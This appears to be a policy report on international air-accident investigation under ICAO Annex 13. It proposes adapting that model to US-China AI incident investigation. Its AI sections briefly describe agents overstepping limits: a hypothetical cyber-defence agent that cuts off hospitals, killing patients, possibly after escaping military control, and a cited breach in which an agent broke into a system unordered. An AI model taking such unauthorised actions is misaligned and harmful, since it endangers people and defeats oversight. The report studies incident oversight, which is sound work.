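Canada's Transportation Safety Board had no authority to run a parallel Annex 13 investigation, so the Canadian government used a separate forensic team. The team's report, *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (Government of Canada, June 2021), concluded that Iran had not credibly explained how and why its Revolutionary Guard Corps shot the aircraft down. It linked the missile operator's mistake to a series of decisions by senior officials. The team had no access to the missile unit, its officers or its records.

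### Azerbaijan Airlines 8243

An Azerbaijan Airlines Embraer 190 flying from Baku to Grozny on 25 December 2024 suffered damage in Russian airspace, crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan. Of the 67 people on board, 38 died. Kazakhstan led the investigation only because the aircraft crashed there, and Russia would have led if it had come down near Grozny.

Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, rejected a suggestion that the Interstate Aviation Committee, a Moscow-based body for former Soviet states, should investigate the crash. Kazakhstan continued to lead the investigation and sent the recorders to Brazil, the State of Design, where the air force's accident investigation centre extracted the data in early January. Azerbaijan, Russia and Brazil took part, and ICAO sent an observer, according to DKNews.kz's *What we know about the Embraer crash near Aktau*.

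The preliminary report, published in February 2025, described two external impacts and a loss of cabin pressure that began eight seconds after the sound of the first, according to extracts in Orda's *AZAL Plane Crash*. On the first anniversary of the crash, Kazakhstan's transport ministry said that warhead fragments had probably caused the damage, but that tests had found no explosives and the fragments' origin was unknown, according to The Astana Times' *AZAL Crash Near Aktau*. That interim statement appears to be the latest document from the investigation.

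Russia and Azerbaijan settled the matter without waiting for further findings. Vladimir Putin apologised three days after the crash but did not accept responsibility, according to Fortune's *Putin apologizes to Azerbaijan and admits Russian air defense was working* (2024). In October 2025 he acknowledged that Russian air defences had brought the aircraft down, Yuz.uz reported. In April 2026 the two foreign ministries announced a settlement that included compensation. Their *Joint Statement* (2026), published by Azerbaijan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, attributed the crash to the "unintended operation" of an air defence system in Russian airspace but did not name who operated it. Azerbaijan dropped its demand that those responsible be punished, according to JAMnews' *Deal on Azerbaijani plane downed by Russian air defences*.

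Kazakhstan's published findings still do not establish where the fragments came from, although Russia's president has in effect answered the question. A final report would embarrass Russia and Azerbaijan by reopening a closed dispute, and Kazakhstan has little reason to hurry because it needs good relations with both. It is also setting up a new organisation to investigate air accidents, according to Forbes.kz's *Расследовать авиакатастрофы в Казахстане будет новая организация* (2026).

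### What each alternative costs

Delegating the investigation to a third state gives the most independent result, because the new lead state decides what to ask as well as controlling the evidence. But the state responsible for the investigation has to agree. Ukraine agreed partly because it could not reach the wreck, while Iran chose not to delegate. The delegate can also be accused of bias. Russia could easily make that argument against the Netherlands, which had lost more citizens than any other country on flight 17 and also led the criminal investigation. The Moscow-based committee that Aliyev rejected would have been open to the accusation that it favored Russia.

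Having a neutral laboratory read the recorders takes fewer resources and is much easier for a suspected state to accept. Iran agreed to it for flight 752 even though it refused Canada an accredited representative, and Russia agreed to it in 1993. The work takes days or weeks, and several governments can watch. But the recorders only show what happened on board. Those from flight 752 held no evidence of what the missile crew were thinking. A suspected state that holds the recorders can also still choose when to send them. Whether a laboratory is neutral depends on the suspected cause. Brazil had no stake in whose missile hit the Embraer, but it would have been a poor choice if investigators had suspected the aircraft's design.

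An ICAO fact-finding mission suits cases where no state is both trusted and willing to investigate. The 1993 mission had four full-time and two part-time staff, and ICAO expected voluntary contributions from six governments to cover its cost. The mission needed the support of a majority of the ICAO Council and could not compel anyone to cooperate, and the Council avoided endorsing its findings. These terms make it easier for a suspected state to cooperate, but they give the victims' families a weaker verdict.

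A parallel inquiry by the affected states needs nobody's permission. It can also force the suspected government to respond. In September 1983 the United States played intercepted recordings of the Soviet pilots to the UN Security Council, and Moscow then admitted for the first time that it had shot the airliner down. Playing the recordings also revealed what the United States could intercept. Without such intelligence, a parallel inquiry usually has little evidence, and states that also take part in the official investigation have to keep its contents out of their own inquiries. In January 2020 the Transportation Safety Board of Canada reminded Canadians in *Status and next steps in the PS752 safety investigation* that it could release nothing about the investigation's progress or results without Iran's permission.

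### An AI incident with a suspect in the lead

Suppose an American cloud company that also works for the Pentagon runs an AI agent that defends its customers' networks. The agent cuts off hospital systems on both sides of the US-Mexico border, and twelve patients die in Texas and three in Mexico. If the country with the most deaths leads the investigation, the United States will lead it. The company blames a faulty update, but Mexico suspects that the agent was a military tool that had escaped military control. The same problem would arise with a Chinese state-owned company and hospitals in Yunnan and Vietnam.

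Mexico's quickest option is to run its own inquiry. It can examine the hospitals' computers and network records on the first day, whereas Canada had much less access to evidence about a missile battery near Tehran. If the company sells the same model commercially, Mexican researchers can test that too. The tests might mislead them, though, because a military version could have different instructions and fewer safeguards. An AI agreement should state that confidentiality covers only what a state receives from the lead state. Otherwise Mexico would have to choose between joining the American investigation and publishing its own evidence.

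The next option is a neutral laboratory. The company would deposit copies of its logs abroad within a day or two, and the laboratory's staff would rerun the agent on the company's premises. But the company exports the logs from its own systems and can leave some out. The 1993 inquiry suggests comparing the suspect's records with records the suspect does not control. In this case, the hospitals, the telephone companies and the cloud company's other customers would all have such records.

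The laboratory would have to be acceptable to both sides and able to work with frontier models. France met the equivalent conditions in 1993. Britain has a capable government institute for testing AI, but China might not see it as neutral in a dispute with the United States, and Singapore might be easier for both to accept. The governments should name the laboratory in advance, because after fifteen deaths they would argue about every candidate.

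Delegating the investigation would be best for Mexico but hardest for Washington to accept, because foreign investigators would want to question engineers who hold security clearances. An agreement could transfer the lead automatically when the lead state's government, or a company working for it, may have caused the incident. It would be better to limit this to incidents where the government used the system involved or the company was developing that system for it, because most large AI developers sell to their governments and a broader rule would take the lead away from states in many ordinary cases. The suspected government would know whether an incident met these conditions, but other states might not. An affected state should therefore be able to request the transfer on reasonable suspicion, and a third party should decide.

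A fact-finding mission would be the slowest choice, because no AI organisation has a council of states with ICAO's standing to order one, even though six investigators would be easy to find. An improvised body would face the same arguments over wording that the ICAO Council had in 1993, without a settled procedure for resolving them.

### When the dispute is about intent

These options work best for establishing physical facts, such as what hit an aircraft or which command shut down a server. They work much worse when the governments agree on those facts but disagree about whether the act was intentional.

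Canadian institutions came to different views of flight 752 within five weeks. In May 2021 an Ontario judge, in a civil case that Iran did not defend, ruled that the missile attack was intentional and an act of terrorism. In June the government's forensic team found no evidence that it was premeditated. The judge and the team applied different tests to different evidence, but neither had seen the orders or questioned the people who fired. For flight 8243, two foreign ministries agreed on the word "unintended" as part of a settlement. The word may well be accurate, but the investigators have published nothing that would let anyone check.

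Outsiders have learned about intent when someone on the inside supplied evidence. In the case of flight 007, the Russian government released the recordings of the military controllers after it replaced the Soviet one. In May 2021, Belarus diverted a Ryanair flight to Minsk over a false bomb threat and arrested a journalist on board. ICAO could not attribute the act to any person or state in its first report, but did so in its revised report of July 2022, after the air traffic controller who had handled the flight left Belarus and gave evidence.

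For an AI agent, the equivalent of the orders is the record of what people instructed it to do. This record matters more than the orders do for a missile, because an AI agent can break into a system without anyone ordering it to, as in the Medicare breach. A government that had ordered an attack could therefore plausibly claim that its agent had acted alone.

Reruns could partly test that claim. Investigators could run the same version of the agent thousands of times on the harmless instructions its owner says it received, and see whether it ever attacks a hospital. If it never does, the owner's account looks doubtful, but rare behaviour might not appear in the tests, and the owner could have supplied a different version or incomplete instructions. If it does, the account becomes believable but not proved.

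Annex 13 would not help much at this point. The security authorities that investigators must alert under paragraph 5.11 may belong to the suspected state, and the safety investigation itself does not assign blame. For flight 17, a Dutch court decided who was responsible. It convicted three men after eight years and with the cooperation of five countries, but could not arrest them. The United States and China would be unlikely to accept any foreign court's jurisdiction over an AI incident that one accused the other of causing on purpose. The dispute would probably end as the one over flight 8243 did, with wording acceptable to both foreign ministries.

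## Publishing the report and following up its recommendations

Accident investigators cannot order an airline or a manufacturer to change anything. Their work prevents accidents only if others read and act on it, so Chapter 6 of Annex 13 sets deadlines for publishing the Final Report and for answering its recommendations. Many governments publish late or not at all.

### The timetable

| Step | Deadline | Paragraph | Type of rule |
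|---|---|---|---|
| Lead state releases facts about a prominent accident | The "early days" | 5.4.5 | Recommended Practice |
| Lead state publishes a preliminary report on a prominent accident | 30 days after the accident | 5.4.6 | Recommended Practice |
| Participating states comment on the draft Final Report | 30 days, or up to 60 on request | 6.3 | Standard |
| Lead state publishes the Final Report | As soon as possible, and within 12 months if possible | 6.5 | Standard |
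| Lead state publishes an interim statement if the report is late | Each anniversary of the accident | 6.6 | Standard |
| A participating state publishes safety issues itself | After consent, or 30 days without a reply | 6.6.1 | Recommended Practice |
| A state answers a safety recommendation | 90 days | 6.10 | Standard |

Annex 13 provides for two kinds of preliminary report. Chapter 7 requires the lead state to send one kind to ICAO and the states involved, but does not require it to publish the report. Paragraph 5.4.6 recommends publishing the other kind, with established facts and an account of the investigation's progress, when the accident draws "heightened public attention". ICAO notes that early facts help keep public information accurate, and that the lead state may consult the other participants before publishing.

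In the hypothetical runway accident, Portugal would have to send its draft to Ireland, Latvia, Canada and the United States. IATA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a guide that the airlines' trade association wrote with ICAO and the pilots' federation IFALPA, puts the comment period at 30 days, which a state can ask to extend to 60. If Canada disputed the finding on a brake valve, Portugal would have to include the substance of Canada's comments in the report or, if Canada preferred, append them. Appended comments may cover only specific technical points that the two sides could not agree on. Ethiopia left the American and French agencies' comments out of its report on flight 302, so both agencies published them separately.

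ICAO also recommends that the lead state let the airline and the manufacturer comment on the draft through their own governments. Passengers' families and pilots' unions have no equivalent right.

Paragraph 6.5 is a Standard that sets a 12-month deadline for publishing the report, but it includes the words "if possible", so a state that publishes after 18 months has not necessarily broken it. Paragraph 6.6 has no such qualification. If the report is late, the lead state must publish a statement on every anniversary of the accident, describing its progress and any safety issues it has found.

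If the lead state stays silent, paragraph 6.6.1 lets a participating state ask it in writing for consent to publish the safety issues. If the lead state agrees or does not reply within 30 days, the participant should publish after coordinating with the other participants. If the lead state refuses, the participant cannot publish under this paragraph. The United States could have tried this when China stopped issuing statements on flight 5735, although the flight data had shown no defect in the aircraft to warn other countries about.

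### Safety recommendations

A safety recommendation is an investigation authority's proposal for preventing further accidents. Under paragraph 6.8, the authority must send one at any stage of the investigation if it thinks someone needs to act promptly. The NTSB, for example, issued its recommendations on the 737 MAX before either lead state had finished its report.

The state that receives a recommendation has 90 days to tell the sender what action it has taken or is considering, or why it will take none. It must monitor the progress of any action it takes, and the sender must record the replies. A regulator may reject a recommendation if it gives reasons, but it may have to defend those reasons after the next accident.

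Investigators can only recommend changes, so they never have to judge their own orders after a later crash. Regulators hold the power to compel changes. They can ground a fleet or issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect or repair a type of aircraft or to change how crews fly it.

ICAO calls some proposals safety recommendations of global concern. These address a systemic weakness that is likely to recur, could have serious consequences worldwide and needs timely action. ICAO has a public web page for them, alongside a library of final reports and a list of the recommendations that investigators have addressed to ICAO itself.

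It is harder to find out whether anyone carried out the recommendations. European investigation authorities share a database that tracks their status. IATA's *Closing the Investigation Gap* (2026), a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation regulators, proposed a similar database for that region and suggested measuring the share of recommendations that states implement. IATA has also built its own collection of recommendations from past reports, partly because advice repeated in several investigations points to a problem that no single country will see.

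### How many investigations end in a published report

In the latest count, a safety report released in March 2026, IATA found completed investigations for only 63 percent of 203 accidents between 2019 and 2023. About 75 had no finished report, although all 203 accidents were more than two years old by then. IATA lobbies for better reporting and uses its own criteria for what counts as an accident, but its figure is fairly easy to check because it depends on whether finished reports exist.

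The completion rate varies widely between regions. Asia-Pacific states completed reports on 23 of 34 accidents. *Global airline safety improves in 2025 despite rise in fatalities*, by Uganda's public broadcaster UBC, gives rates of 19 percent for Africa and 81 percent for the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. UBC describes these reports as completed "on time", but IATA counted all completed reports, including late ones.

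Far fewer meet the 12-month target. AirlineRatings' *IATA Urges Timely, Thorough & Public Accident Reports* describes an earlier count of 214 investigations from 2018 to 2022, of which only 31, or about one in seven, had produced a report within a year. Compliance with the anniversary statement seems to be even worse, at under 10 percent according to IATA's Asia-Pacific paper, even though this duty takes the least work and has no "if possible" attached.

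There are some signs of improvement. *Driving Safety*, a 2025 paper by the airlines', manufacturers' and pilots' organisations (IATA, ICCAIA and IFALPA), gave a completion rate of 57 percent for 269 accidents between 2018 and 2023. FlightGlobal's *ICAO indicates improving trend in timeliness and availability of investigation reports* gives ICAO's view that the share is rising. However, the two IATA figures cover overlapping years and the second came later, so part of the increase may come from older investigations being finished.

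A published report may not be independent. Iran published its report on flight 752 but left out most of what the military had done. The Commonwealth of Independent States has the best completion rate, but it is also the region served by the Moscow-based committee that Azerbaijan's president refused to let investigate flight 8243.

ICAO audits every member state's safety oversight, including its accident investigation system, and scores how fully the state has implemented the rules. According to IATA, the scores show general compliance with Annex 13 but do not specifically measure timeliness or the quality of reports. A state with good laws and manuals could presumably score well even if it left investigations unfinished.

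### Why reports come late

Lawyers and the industry emphasise different causes of delay. *Silence as Risk* (Stovold, Wilson and Bond, 2026), an analysis by a law firm that writes for aviation insurers, calls parallel criminal or judicial proceedings the most common source. In some countries prosecutors restrict access to evidence, or safety investigators wait for the criminal case to end. The analysis also lists national security, conflicts of interest, lack of resources, responsibility split between authorities, and fear of embarrassment.

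IATA puts more weight on capacity. It lists shortages of money and skilled investigators, large accidents that overwhelm a small authority, and investigators who still work inside a ministry or the aviation regulator. Insurers' lawyers probably see more of the disputed cases, while IATA's database includes many minor accidents in which nobody died and no prosecutor took an interest. IATA recommends a survey to identify the causes, so both lists are informed opinion.

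Searle, IATA's safety director, suggests a more awkward explanation in *The Safety Paradox* (2026), which is that accidents have become so rare that many states have lost the ability to investigate them. This is plausible for small countries, but experienced authorities have long backlogs too. Stovold and colleagues counted more than 25 open field investigations at Britain's AAIB in May 2026, the oldest dating from June 2022.

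ICAO has responded with an amendment that applies from November 2028 and contains no sanctions. According to ICAO, some states had terminated investigations or transferred them to other bodies, and the final report then came late or never. Stovold and colleagues interpret the change to mean that a lead state will have to complete and publish its investigation as well as open it, and will no longer be able to suspend it because of a criminal case. They were working from official descriptions because ICAO had not yet published the consolidated text.

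### Air India 171

On 12 June 2025 a Boeing 787-8 flying from Ahmedabad to London Gatwick as Air India flight 171 crashed into a medical hostel shortly after take-off, killing 241 people on board and 19 on the ground. India leads the investigation through its Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau, which is separate from the British agency with the same initials.

The Indian bureau published a preliminary report on 12 July 2025, 30 days after the Air India crash. According to The Week's *One year of Air India tragedy* (2026), investigators found that the cockpit's fuel control switches had moved to "cutoff" and the engines had failed. Someone tried to restart the engines, but the aircraft was already too low. The finding does not establish who or what moved the switches. In July 2026 the government told parliament that the manufacturer's checks on the switch had so far found no abnormality,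 according to Mehta's *Air India AI-171 Crash*.

India missed the 12-month target for publishing its final report on the AI-171 crash. Gajara's *AI-171 Crash* attributes the delay to unfinished work with the NTSB, Boeing and the engine maker GE Aerospace, including the engine analysis. Foreign participation gives India expertise it would otherwise lack, but it also makes India's timetable depend on foreign laboratories. The engine analysis has the same weakness as Boeing's role in the MAX inquiries, because GE Aerospace is examining engines it built.

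On the first anniversary the bureau issued the statement that paragraph 6.6 requires, although a pilots' organisation had opposed an interim report, saying it would cause confusion. According to Prokerala's *Ahmedabad plane crash* (2026), the bureau confirmed that it was still analysing the evidence and would release the Final Report after international consultation. Press coverage of the statement mentions no new safety issue. The following month the government told parliament that there had been no delay, a claim barely consistent with the deadline for the Final Report, which applies only "if possible".

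The Supreme Court of India is meanwhile hearing petitions from a non-governmental organisation, a law student and the father of one of the pilots, who want an independent, court-monitored inquiry. The bureau opposes the petitions. In an affidavit, it cited an "absolute statutory prohibition" on giving the cockpit recordings to the public or to any outside committee, according to The Pioneer's *Draft final probe report in Ahmedabad plane crash to be ready* (2026). According to Yadav's *Air India crash report likely in Oct*, it also argued that a parallel inquiry would have no legal basis because Indian law and the treaty framework give the bureau exclusive authority to investigate.

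The bureau's position on the recordings is well supported, since paragraph 5.12.5 requires states to keep cockpit audio from the public. Its treaty argument is weaker because the bureau relied on Article 26 of the Chicago Convention, which does not apply to an Indian aircraft that crashes in India. The Annex does not forbid a judicial inquiry either, and recommends that judicial authorities and safety investigators cooperate.

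Confidentiality has made the public argument over the Ahmedabad crash worse. Some press accounts have blamed a pilot, and India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau used its statement on the anniversary of the crash to reject incorrect and speculative coverage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AAIB Issues Interim Statement On Ahmedabad Plane Crash Probe* (2026). But the bureau cannot play the cockpit recording in public to refute a rumour, so until the Final Report appears, people have only its statements to weigh against the press accounts.

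In July 2026 the government promised to file the draft report with the court in a sealed cover in the first week of October (The Pioneer's *Final report of AAIB in Ahmedabad plane crash to be filed* (2026)). It also agreed that the Federation of Indian Pilots could send material to the bureau, which would consider it if necessary. Annex 13 lists drafts as protected records, but the arrangement is probably permissible because a sealed filing keeps the draft from the public and a court may be the competent authority that decides on disclosure. The risk is that a court that reads the draft might suggest changes, even though investigators are supposed to have unrestricted authority over their own work.

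On 18 November the government asked the court for two to three more weeks for the final report on Air India 171 (James, 2026, *Air India 171 final report due in 2-3 weeks, court told*). The third week ends on 9 December 2026. The petitioners complained of repeated delays and again asked for an independent inquiry, as Mehta reported in *Air India AI 171 Crash*. The court chose to wait for the report before deciding whether to order anything further.

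### Whether published investigations make flying safer

The accident rate fell from 3.72 per million flights in 2005 to 1.32 in 2025, a drop of nearly two thirds. IATA credits safety management systems, technology, training and a stronger safety culture. Accident reports influenced all of these, but so did better engines, cheaper computers, stricter regulators and airlines' own data, and the accident rate alone does not show how much each contributed. The rate also fell while states were leaving a large share of reports unfinished.

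Follow-up is easier to trace in single cases. Air France flight 447 crashed into the South Atlantic in 2009, and searchers took nearly two years to find the wreckage. By IATA's account, the French investigation published three preliminary reports before it finished in 2012, and it led to changes in aircraft components, flight recorders and pilot training. Within months of the crash, European regulators had ordered airlines to replace the suspect airspeed sensors, so the investigation's early findings led to some changes before the Final Report was published.

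The best statistical studies look at whether airlines improve after accidents. *Learning from Complexity* (2002), by Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Ni Sullivan, found that American airlines whose past accidents and incidents had varied causes went on to have fewer accidents than those whose mishaps all had similar causes. This may be because varied causes push a company to look beyond blaming the pilot. The effect mainly benefited specialised airlines. Larger generalist airlines seemed to learn more from other airlines' experience and from improvements in technology.

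In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016), Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley used American data from 1990 to 2007 to compare each airline with itself over time, which removes fixed differences between companies. Airlines improved after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear warning signs. This gives some support for having investigators classify near misses, because the people involved may not notice how close they came to an accident.

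Neither study isolates the effect of a published report. An airline may change after a crash because its managers were frightened, its insurers raised their premiums, or the regulator sent inspectors. Both studies also used American airlines. The law requires the NTSB to report publicly on their accidents, so the studies had no unpublished investigations for comparison. Comparing countries would not easily solve this, because states that publish good reports on time also tend to have good regulators.

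Serious accidents are also now too rare to give much statistical certainty. IATA (2026) counted 51 accidents on 38.7 million flights in 2025. Eight were fatal, and two of those accounted for more than half the deaths on board.

The evidence better supports a more modest claim, that missing reports leave the industry ignorant. IATA has kept some accidents in a residual category for years because too little has been published to classify them. It could say much more about a freighter that crashed on take-off in Louisville in 2025, because the NTSB quickly released its finding of cracks in the parts that attached an engine to the wing. Other operators can check their own aircraft for cracks, but they don't know what to check for when an accident is too poorly documented to classify.

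### Who would act on an AI recommendation

Investigators of the faulty pharmacy model might recommend that the developer test children's doses before every update. In aviation, investigators would send such a recommendation to the regulator that certified the product, and the regulator could make it compulsory. An AI exchange would need substitutes for several things that aviation regulators do.

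Each government would need an office to receive recommendations, with a duty to answer them by a deadline. The office would not need regulatory powers, because Annex 13 requires only an answer. In the United States, CAISI could pass a recommendation to the company and send back the company's reply, including its reasons if it refused. The other government would then at least learn whether anyone had fixed the fault. Annex 13's deadline of ninety days is too long for a flaw in a model that the company may replace within months, but it would suit recommendations about working practices, such as how soon a developer reviews its agents' runs.

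Compelling a company to act is harder. CAISI could not order a developer to withdraw a product, but China's Cyberspace Administration, as a regulator, probably could. China might therefore turn an American recommendation into an order, while a Chinese recommendation to the United States would depend on the company's goodwill. Chinese negotiators could fairly object to this, and the United States could answer the objection only by giving an agency the power to act on serious findings.

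The fix would then have to reach every copy of the model. An airworthiness directive works because states know which aircraft are on their registers. Updating a model that runs only on its developer's servers is easier than fixing aircraft, because one update changes the model in every country at once. But releasing a corrected version of an open-weight model does not change the copies people have already downloaded. Recommendations would have to go to the companies that host and deploy those copies, and would never reach some of them.

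Somebody also has to check that the correction works. An aviation inspector can examine a new part, but outsiders have difficulty judging a developer's assurance that it has corrected a model. The affected state could keep the inputs that caused the failure, along with similar ones it had not shown the developer, and run them all on the new version. The unseen inputs would help show whether the developer had fixed more than the examples in the report.

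Finally, governments would need a public record of recommendations and replies. Recommendations that describe how to break into a system could help attackers, so governments should withhold these and the replies to them until the company fixes the flaw or a set period ends. Without the time limit, a company could keep a flaw secret by never fixing it.

Aviation regulators have worked out some practical steps for exchanging safety data. The United States' *Global Safety Information Management Exchange* (2024), a guide that Australia co-sponsored, is based on an exchange between the FAA and another authority. It advises regulators to agree first on a specific safety question, then on confidentiality, and then on the legal terms. It also recommends starting with public data, which costs little and builds trust before the two sides share anything sensitive. It warns that data that companies must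 submit by law may be open to public disclosure, while American law protects some voluntary reports.

An AI exchange could follow most of this, and two governments could start by comparing what each knows about published incidents. But the guide assumes that each side has a regulator that routinely collects safety data from industry and has a strong working relationship with it. Neither the voluntary testing agreements in the United States nor the one-hour cybersecurity reports in China yet provide this for AI models.

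## Choosing how much of Annex 13 to adopt for AI

The United States and China have promised to warn each other about serious AI incidents but have published almost nothing about how they will do it. An arrangement based on Annex 13 could stop at warnings, add a joint review after each serious event, or go as far as a full investigation in which the other country takes part. Each step requires more from each country's companies and government.

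### The US-China channel so far

On 20 September 2026, after talks in New York with the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, Sedensky (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Bessent*. China's state news agency, Xinhua, wrote only that the two men had discussed issues relating to AI. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Beijing had not said by the next day whether it accepted, and that the two sides had kept chip export controls out of the proposal.

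The White House announced an agreement on 25 September, and China's State Council confirmed it a day later. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The American text promises "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The Chinese text has "AI" instead of "SI". Neither defines an incident, names an office or sets a deadline. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The channel therefore rests on two matching sentences in press material, which specify less than an ICAO Recommended Practice, because a Recommended Practice sets out what a state should do. On 3 October the news site Axios was still describing an emergency notification system as something the United States was going "to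 propose" (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*).

Chinese officials have been vaguer. On 24 September a commerce ministry spokesman told reporters that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI within their economic and trade consultations (Securities Times, 2026). Four days later a reporter asked the foreign ministry whether China, which had favoured broad multilateral rules, now accepted the narrower American idea of alerts between particular countries (Sputnik's Chinese service, 2026). The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that the United Nations should play the central role in governing AI, and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States through the AI dialogue (Xinhua's Japanese service, 2026).

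In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct channel through which either nation could promptly alert the other to serious incidents "involving its models", as Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) paraphrased him. He also warned that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide". China's ambassador, Xie Feng, told the same audience that cooperation might not resolve every challenge but that "none can be resolved without it" (ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026)).

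A week later the governments had still not published who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent's account of the meeting, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), covers military AI, chips and trade but not the channel. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

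The trigger, the operator and the deadline thus remain unpublished. Bessent's description of the trigger may cause trouble if it reaches the final text. Under his wording, the developer's country would give warnings about "its models", whereas paragraph 4.1 of Annex 13 puts the main duty to notify on the country where the event happens. That country will often know first. If a Chinese model injured patients in Ohio, American officials would hear of it before Beijing did, and Bessent's wording does not require them to pass it on.

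Who runs the incident channel matters because the dialogue grew out of trade talks. Wang Zhiyuan, a Chinese technology commentator, wrote in Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) that the channel was still a concept and that China had not clearly said who would run its end. He thought the unresolved issue was who decides whether a threat to national security is serious, because China would not accept a threshold that only one side defines. Wang is not an official, but any negotiator would face the same question.

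### Warning only

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, published the most detailed plan for a warning channel several months before the governments agreed on one. Its researchers, Elmgren and Koh, propose a voluntary arrangement for the two countries to share technical facts, with no enforceable commitments. They define an AI incident as a discrete event in which a system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. This definition excludes gradual problems, such as a slow decline in a model's performance. It would probably also exclude the Medicare breach, which didn't require a large-scale response.

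They want a new channel because the old ones have failed. China did not answer calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American and a Chinese military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. Calls on a separate defence telephone link require 48 hours' notice. Anyone who did answer would probably lack the expertise to judge what a model's misbehaviour meant.

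Their remedies are to house the channel in civilian agencies, formally recognize it with provisions for renewal, and use it regularly when nothing is wrong. The American end could copy the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which has a State Department director and a military deputy, but with a deputy from CAISI instead.

The advice on regular use is convincing, for the same reason that frequent contact helps accident investigators. Kelly and colleagues' title also mentions the need for "a habit of talking". The argument for civilian hosts is weaker. Elmgren and Koh reason that military institutions are more exposed to political shocks, but China suspended climate talks as well as military ones in retaliation for Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan.

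Elmgren and Koh also consider whether China would demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier mechanisms. They expect fewer such demands if both governments see a benefit for themselves, and they find some signs that both do. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi has spoken of "technological loss of control". But the tariff truce may also come up in Miami, where a channel that began in trade talks would be easy to withhold.

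A warning can also stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that a technical event could look like an attack if countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. American and Chinese security experts also worry about this. In a scenario they describe in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network, which could leave a government minutes to decide whether the other side had struck. Their proposals include a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI (The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*). Nobody can verify a message in a few minutes, so the recipient would have to judge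 it by the sender's record. Sending dozens of accurate messages about minor incidents would help build that record.

### Joint review after the event

In a report for the same institute, Godek and Elmgren go further and propose a standing US-China dialogue. They model it on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. Through the dialogue, the governments would develop shared definitions, exchange information routinely, set up notification procedures, and hold consultations and a review after an incident, introducing these measures in phases.

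Godek and Elmgren argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain such dialogues if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. But in August 2022 China cancelled meetings under the maritime agreement and also the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, another channel they want to adapt for AI. The maritime meetings resumed only in April 2024. An AI incident in those twenty months would probably not have been reviewed.

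At this level, each government would give its own account but could not check the other's. The joint review of the 737 MAX did better without a treaty right, because the FAA invited foreign regulators, including China's, to read Boeing's certification papers. Two governments could do this case by case, and each could learn something if the other refused. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, but warns that distrust could hinder even that.

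There is some Chinese academic support for talks, but it is general. After the Beijing summit in May, Fudan University's centre on AI governance (Fudan University, 2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising" and credited the summit with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework. The channel did not exist when the centre wrote this, so it is weak evidence of how Chinese scholars would see a foreign investigator in a Chinese laboratory.

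### Full investigation

No published proposal would give the United States and China rights to take part in each other's AI investigations. Existing proposals are for national bodies. Chatzipanagiotis wants independent investigation authorities in the European Union, and the American computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has been calling for a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled on the NTSB, for about a decade.

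The United States has tried something close to this in cybersecurity. In 2022 the Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, inspired by the NTSB. In 2024 the board published a severe report on how hackers linked to China had broken into American officials' Microsoft email accounts the year before. The board could not subpoena documents, and some of its members worked for technology companies. In January 2025 the department dismissed all the members while they were examining Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. This was easy to do because Congress had never written the board into law. An AI investigator would need a statute, and preferably full-time staff who do not also work for companies in the industry.

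California adopted incident reporting in SB 53, but not independent investigation. A state investigator would still be useful because many of the leading developers have their headquarters in California. It could question them without waiting for Congress to act, though it would need the federal government's help to deal with a foreign government.

Allies could try the full procedure first. Australia and the United States have a recent incident, a cooperative company and no reason to fear each other's investigators. They could reinvestigate the Medicare breach under Annex 13's rules, with an Australian lead and an American accredited representative, and find out which rules fail. The rehearsal would be unusual because the facts are already largely known, but for the same reason mistakes would do little harm.

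### What must exist first

| What is needed | Lowest level that needs it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared definition of an incident | Warning | State laws with high thresholds for harm | Cybersecurity rules, which cover damage to networks |
| A duty on companies to report to their own government | Warning | California and New York, for frontier developers | Network operators, for cybersecurity incidents |
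| Logs that last long enough | Joint review | Mostly company policy, often 30 to 90 days | Network logs for at least six months under the Cybersecurity Law |
| An independent investigator | Full investigation | None for AI | None for AI |

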